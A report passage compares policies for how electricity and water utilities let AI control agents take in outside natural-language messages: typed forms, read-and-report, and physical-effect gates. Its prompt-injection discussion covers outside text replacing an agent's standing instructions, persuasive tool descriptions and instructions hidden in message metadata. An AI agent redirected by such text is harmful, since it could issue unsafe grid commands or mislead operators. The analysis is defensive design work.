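### A reader that reports to a person

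California's outage agents are the clearest example of the read-and-report policy in use. They read notes from other companies, and staff make the decisions. Khuhro adds that requests go through several stages, starting 90 to 120 days ahead. By the time a request reaches real-time operations, it must include every attribute, and all the modelling must have been checked. A request that arrives early as prose can therefore be turned into a complete set of fields before anyone operates a switch.

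This policy keeps information that doesn't fit a predefined form, and because the reader has no tools, it cannot operate equipment, whatever the text leads it to write. The policy also fits the allied agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk work. But people may need the help most when they have the least time to check it. According to slides from NLR, control-room operators most need assistance during abnormal and emergency operation.

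The policy depends on the person who reads the report. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents in network operations, lists unclear ownership and automation bias (relying too much on automated output) as causes of failed approval, in addition to the fatigue and time pressure discussed earlier. The review found no study that focused mainly on how people work with an operational agent over a long period. It also suggests that junior staff may benefit from an agent's guidance but miss errors that look plausible, while experienced staff may catch subtler errors but lose time to long explanations.

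Experiments in other settings have had mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias at the US Military Academy than among the general public. Grid operators may be more like the military group because they also train for their decisions, but neither experiment took place in a control room.

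### A check of the physical effect

A control agent can propose an unsafe command without reading anything hostile, so an operator needs a release gate whether or not the agent accepts outside text. With the gate in place, refusing outside text loses useful information and may add little safety. Rafy comes closest to this position, treating prompt injection as just a source of arbitrary, correctly formatted commands for the gate to check.

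Rafy does not recommend dropping other protections. A gate does not keep confidential information out of an agent's replies or determine whether an objective is legitimate. For example, a persuasive message might lead the agent to give one aggregator all the spare capacity on a feeder. The gate would allow this if the voltage stayed within its band, even if the operator's rules required sharing.

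A gate also cannot make a misled agent useful. In one of Xia's tests, a simple script approved requests without asking for the gate's check. When the check was voluntary, 72 of the script's 298 runs ended in a voltage violation. When the grid carried out only changes the gate had approved, none did, but the script also released no solar power. Text that keeps an agent proposing commands the gate rejects could cause the same loss of service.

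*The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) also favours accepting prose, but with different safeguards. It proposes a standard message layer where organisations can apply authorisation, provenance tracking, auditing and other checks to every agent, whoever built it. That would make the checks more consistent, but a plant would still need to check the physical effect of acting on a message.

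### The solar request under each policy

The prose version of the aggregator's request contained figures that would fit in a form, a false assurance about the feeder, and an offer to take half now and the rest later.

| Policy | What happens to the request | What the operator loses | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed only | Software reads the units, kilowatts and times | The offer to take half, unless the form has a field for it | False values pass the format check |
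| Read and report | The reader summarises the request and an engineer decides | Some of the engineer's time, and quick automatic approval | The engineer believes the assurance or misses an error in the summary |
| Effect check | The agent proposes half now and half later, and the gate checks each step | Very little of the content | The text redirects the agent, or the gate relies on false data |

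The typed-only policy offers the best tradeoff for this request. It keeps the false assurance from reaching a model or an engineer, and the request is common enough to justify adding a field for the offer. A slightly better form could also provide the flexibility that the other policies preserve.

### An emergency notice that no form anticipated

Suppose two transmission lines supply the operator's east substation, each through its own transformer. At 13:10 an agent run by the transmission company sends this notice: "A grass fire is close to one of our lines into your east substation. We will probably switch it off at about 13:20. The other transformer would then carry all the solar power coming back from your feeders and may overheat. Please cut exports before then."

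Under the typed-only policy, the solar form has no field for this message, though a more general emergency form could cover part of it. *System State Notifications*, from the Belgian transmission operator Elia, uses three named states: emergency, blackout and restoration. A typed notice could give a state, a place and a time, but not the fire or the second transformer. If software rejected the prose and did nothing else, people might not learn of the danger until 13:20. A typed-only operator therefore needs a rule that any rejected message from a known neighbour triggers an alarm and goes to a person.

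A reader could raise that alarm with the time and place at the top and the original text underneath. The engineer could phone the transmission company and cut exports within a few minutes. The main dangers are that nobody is in the control room, that the summary leaves out 13:20, and that the alarm looks like all the others.

With an effect check, the agent could propose a cut within seconds, and the gate would release it if the voltage stayed above the lower limit. The gate would do so even if the notice were false, and the owners would lose income. It would be worse if the notice were true and the agent ignored it, because the gate examines proposed commands and does nothing when the agent fails to propose one. The gate's network twin would also keep treating the line as available until someone or something updated it.

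A limited exception seems reasonable. The operator could let an authenticated emergency notice trigger a preset 15-minute cut in exports while an engineer calls back. The text could start only that cut, and could not change its size or raise any limit. A cap on repeated cuts would keep a false sender from shutting off the solar units all afternoon.

Control rooms already use both structured systems and conversation. ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, has a procedure for posting energy emergency notices to RCIS, a message system shared by grid coordinators. ENTSO-E's *TSO coordination* describes a system through which European transmission operators have exchanged real-time data since 2013. Operators who see a change they cannot explain call the other operator immediately, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Blackout warnings came too late over telephone hot line*.

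The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada shows why an operator might need natural-language reports from outside. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had failed without its operators knowing. That left phone calls and direct analogue readings as the only ways to monitor the system. Callers included a nuclear plant, the neighbouring utility AEP and two regional coordinators.

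AEP reported that a shared line had tripped and reclosed at 14:27. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed this as either inaccurate or irrelevant and did not follow up. The operator did not compare AEP's information with the actual breaker positions until AEP later reported that a 345-kilovolt circuit had tripped and stayed out. By 15:42, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines had failed.

A control agent that always trusted its operator's readings over a neighbour's report could repeat this mistake, and so could a gate that was given the same outdated readings. But accepting natural-language messages is not enough either, because FirstEnergy's staff received the calls and still missed the problem. When a neighbour's warning conflicts with local readings, someone should have to find out why.

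This suggests that a warning in outside text can be enough to delay a risky change or trigger a small preset precaution, but an assurance should never be enough to permit a risky change. The rule has limits because an apparently cautious action can also do harm. For example, cutting too much generation could leave customers short of power.

### Operators already take spoken instructions

People in control rooms act on natural-language instructions from other organisations every day, so it isn't clear why an agent should refuse them. The NERC standard COM-002 is the best precedent because it sets out how people should handle such instructions. The US energy regulator approved the current version (FERC, 2015), which was written partly in response to a recommendation from the 2003 blackout investigation to tighten emergency communications.

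NERC's standard *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* requires a three-part exchange for an Operating Instruction, which is a command to change or preserve the state of equipment, given by staff who run the high-voltage grid in real time. General information and discussion of possible options do not count. The issuer gives the instruction, the receiver repeats its substance or asks to hear it again, and the issuer confirms the repetition or gives the instruction again.

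If the receiver does not respond or understand, the issuer has to take another action. In an emergency, enforcement allows no exceptions to the three-part exchange. In NERC (2013), a collection of industry comments on a draft, one commenter objected that repeating an instruction can make a fragile situation worse. Software could repeat a message in seconds, so the objection is weaker for agents, unless a person at the other end has to confirm.

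The precedent covers fewer messages than the objection implies. Under COM-002, these instructions come from reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators. An aggregator is not one of them, and its solar request is not a command. The transmission company's notice is a better match. It reports a fire, which is information, but its "please cut exports" could be an instruction if the company has authority to give one.

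The repeat-back requirement also applies only to spoken instructions between two people, so it would not cover an instruction that one agent sends another. Newer rules still assume that people will be the ones communicating. PJM (2026), a large US grid operator, lists a proposed standard for large computing loads that covers Operating Instructions and "interpersonal communications", NERC's term for communication between individuals.

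Utilities add their own rules. *Communications*, a document from the Washington State utility SnoPUD, requires staff to identify themselves and confirm whom they are talking to before giving or taking switching orders. The table compares these human practices with possible versions for agents.

| Practice between people | Version for agents | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver repeats the instruction | The agent returns totals, places and times for confirmation | A redirected agent can repeat a harmful instruction perfectly |
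| Staff confirm whom they are talking to (SnoPUD) | Software checks a signature and a registry | The signature does not show what led the sending agent to write the message |
| Both sides use agreed equipment names and time formats | Both agents use the same typed fields | Very little |
| Staff train before handling instructions | The operator tests the agent before connecting it | A model update can change how the agent responds |
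| Grid operators review the protocol every year | The operator reviews the agent's logs | A year is too long if the model changes every few months |

The largest difference between a language model agent and an engineer answering the phone is that outside text in the model's prompt can replace its standing instructions. A caller can deceive an engineer, but normally can't replace the engineer's standing orders just by saying something. Wording that works on one utility's agent may also work on others that use the same model.

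People do not always handle messages better than agents, as the FirstEnergy calls show. An agent could repeat back every instruction without forgetting and immediately compare it with breaker data. COM-002 is therefore a good model for confirming a message, but it gives little reason to let an agent obey one. For the transmission company's notice, the operator could use the agent to prepare the confirmation but keep the exchange itself between people.

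### Text that enters by another route

Even with the direct channel closed, outside text can still reach the agent through the documents, tickets, alarm notes and tool outputs described earlier. ASD's ACSC warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. If an operator blocks natural language messages from the aggregator but connects the aggregator's tool, the agent still reads the aggregator's text in the tool's description.

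A structured message can also carry free text outside its comment fields. According to *CoordX Types*, two early languages for agent communication, KQML and FIPA's, fixed the outer structure of a message but not the language of its content. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a similar weakness in modern systems, where instructions hidden in the metadata of a valid message can get past filters that scan only the main content.

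Staff can also unintentionally give outside language a route to the control agent. An engineer who takes a call from the transmission company may type a summary of it into the agent. The caller's message then arrives with the engineer's authority, so the agent has less reason to treat it cautiously. The engineer could instead enter the facts in a form that records the caller as the source.

A typed-only policy therefore has to cover everything in the agent's context. Closing only the direct channel still reduces how many outsiders can reach the agent and how often each can try. But hostile text can still arrive through other channels, so closing the direct one is not a reason to remove the gate.

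### When advice becomes action

FERC's distinction between a command and a discussion of options is useful for agents too. An agent that suggests three ways to protect the transformer is advising. If its preferred option takes effect unless someone objects within a minute, the agent is acting, even if the screen labels the option a recommendation.

The change can also happen gradually. Rafy warns that the safety boundary moves when workflow software turns a model's recommendation into an authorised command, or when repeated suggestions create automation bias. In both cases the agent gains influence while its formal permissions stay the same.

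An operator could track how often engineers change or reject the agent's advice. A rate near zero might mean the advice is excellent or that nobody checks it. Drills that include a recommendation known to be wrong would help show which is true. If engineers approve the wrong recommendation, the operator should treat the agent as one that acts and apply the stricter rules.

The distinction matters most for safety decisions. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler, chief executive of the security company Darktrace Federal, says officials are cautious about using language models for these decisions because the models are unpredictable and hard to explain. Both problems remain when the model only advises. A person can compensate for them given time and separate information, but not from the model's summary alone.

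### What small utilities can run

A small utility may have one operator on duty at night and no engineer to maintain a network model. COM-002 already requires less of local distributors. They must train staff before those staff receive spoken instructions, and they must follow the three-part exchange in emergencies, but they don't have to write their own protocols or review them every year.

Running the models need not be expensive. Xia's 1,500 agent runs cost $61 in total, ranging from about a quarter of a cent per run with the cheapest model to about 8 cents with the most expensive. The independent meter test takes a fraction of a millisecond. But the gate also needs accurate network records, a working digital twin and meters that report separately from the solar vendors. A utility without these cannot adopt the effect-check policy safely.

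The read-and-report policy needs staff who are free to read the reports, and another page of summaries may not help if the only operator is already handling a fault. Typed requests and a telephone number are probably the best starting point for a small utility, because conventional software can reject anything outside the form and leave the existing limits in place. Several utilities could share one form, which would save each from designing its own and give aggregators one set of definitions.

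Water utilities face the same choice with less published experience. The *Water Online* column described earlier, by six authors preparing a sector guide to safe AI use, argues that neither hype nor fear helps a utility decide what to do now. A small waterworks can start by considering individual messages. It can accept a chlorine delivery date through a form, but it should pass a neighbour's warning about contamination to a person in full.

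### Which input suits which decision

An operator can apply a different policy to each kind of decision. In the table, E marks a cell based mainly on tests or documented practice, and J marks one based mainly on judgement. The tests used simulations or office tasks, so an E does not mean anyone has shown the arrangement to be safe in a working plant.

| Decision | Reversibility, time and possible harm | Typed only | Read and report | Effect check |
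|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review an outage planned for next month | Easy to reverse; weeks; low | J: form fields, with notes going straight to staff | E: fields and notes, as in California | J: fields and notes, with a gate before any switching |
| Raise solar export near the voltage limit | Limit reversible, damage not; minutes to hours; moderate | E: numbers and fixed choices, with a gate | J: prose, if the engineer also sees independent readings | E: prose, only with an independent-meter gate |
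| Cut solar export after a neighbour's warning | Easy to reverse; minutes; high if ignored | J: state, place and time, with details by phone | J: full text in an alarm, followed by a call | J: full text, which can trigger only a preset cut |
| Open a line or disconnect customers | Partly reversible; seconds to minutes; high | J: typed commands from authorised grid operators | J: full text to a person, who confirms by phone | E: prose only if the gate's line ratings are reliable |
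| Change a safety system's settings | Harm may be permanent; little or no time; severe | J: no outside input | J: no outside input to the agent | J: no outside input |
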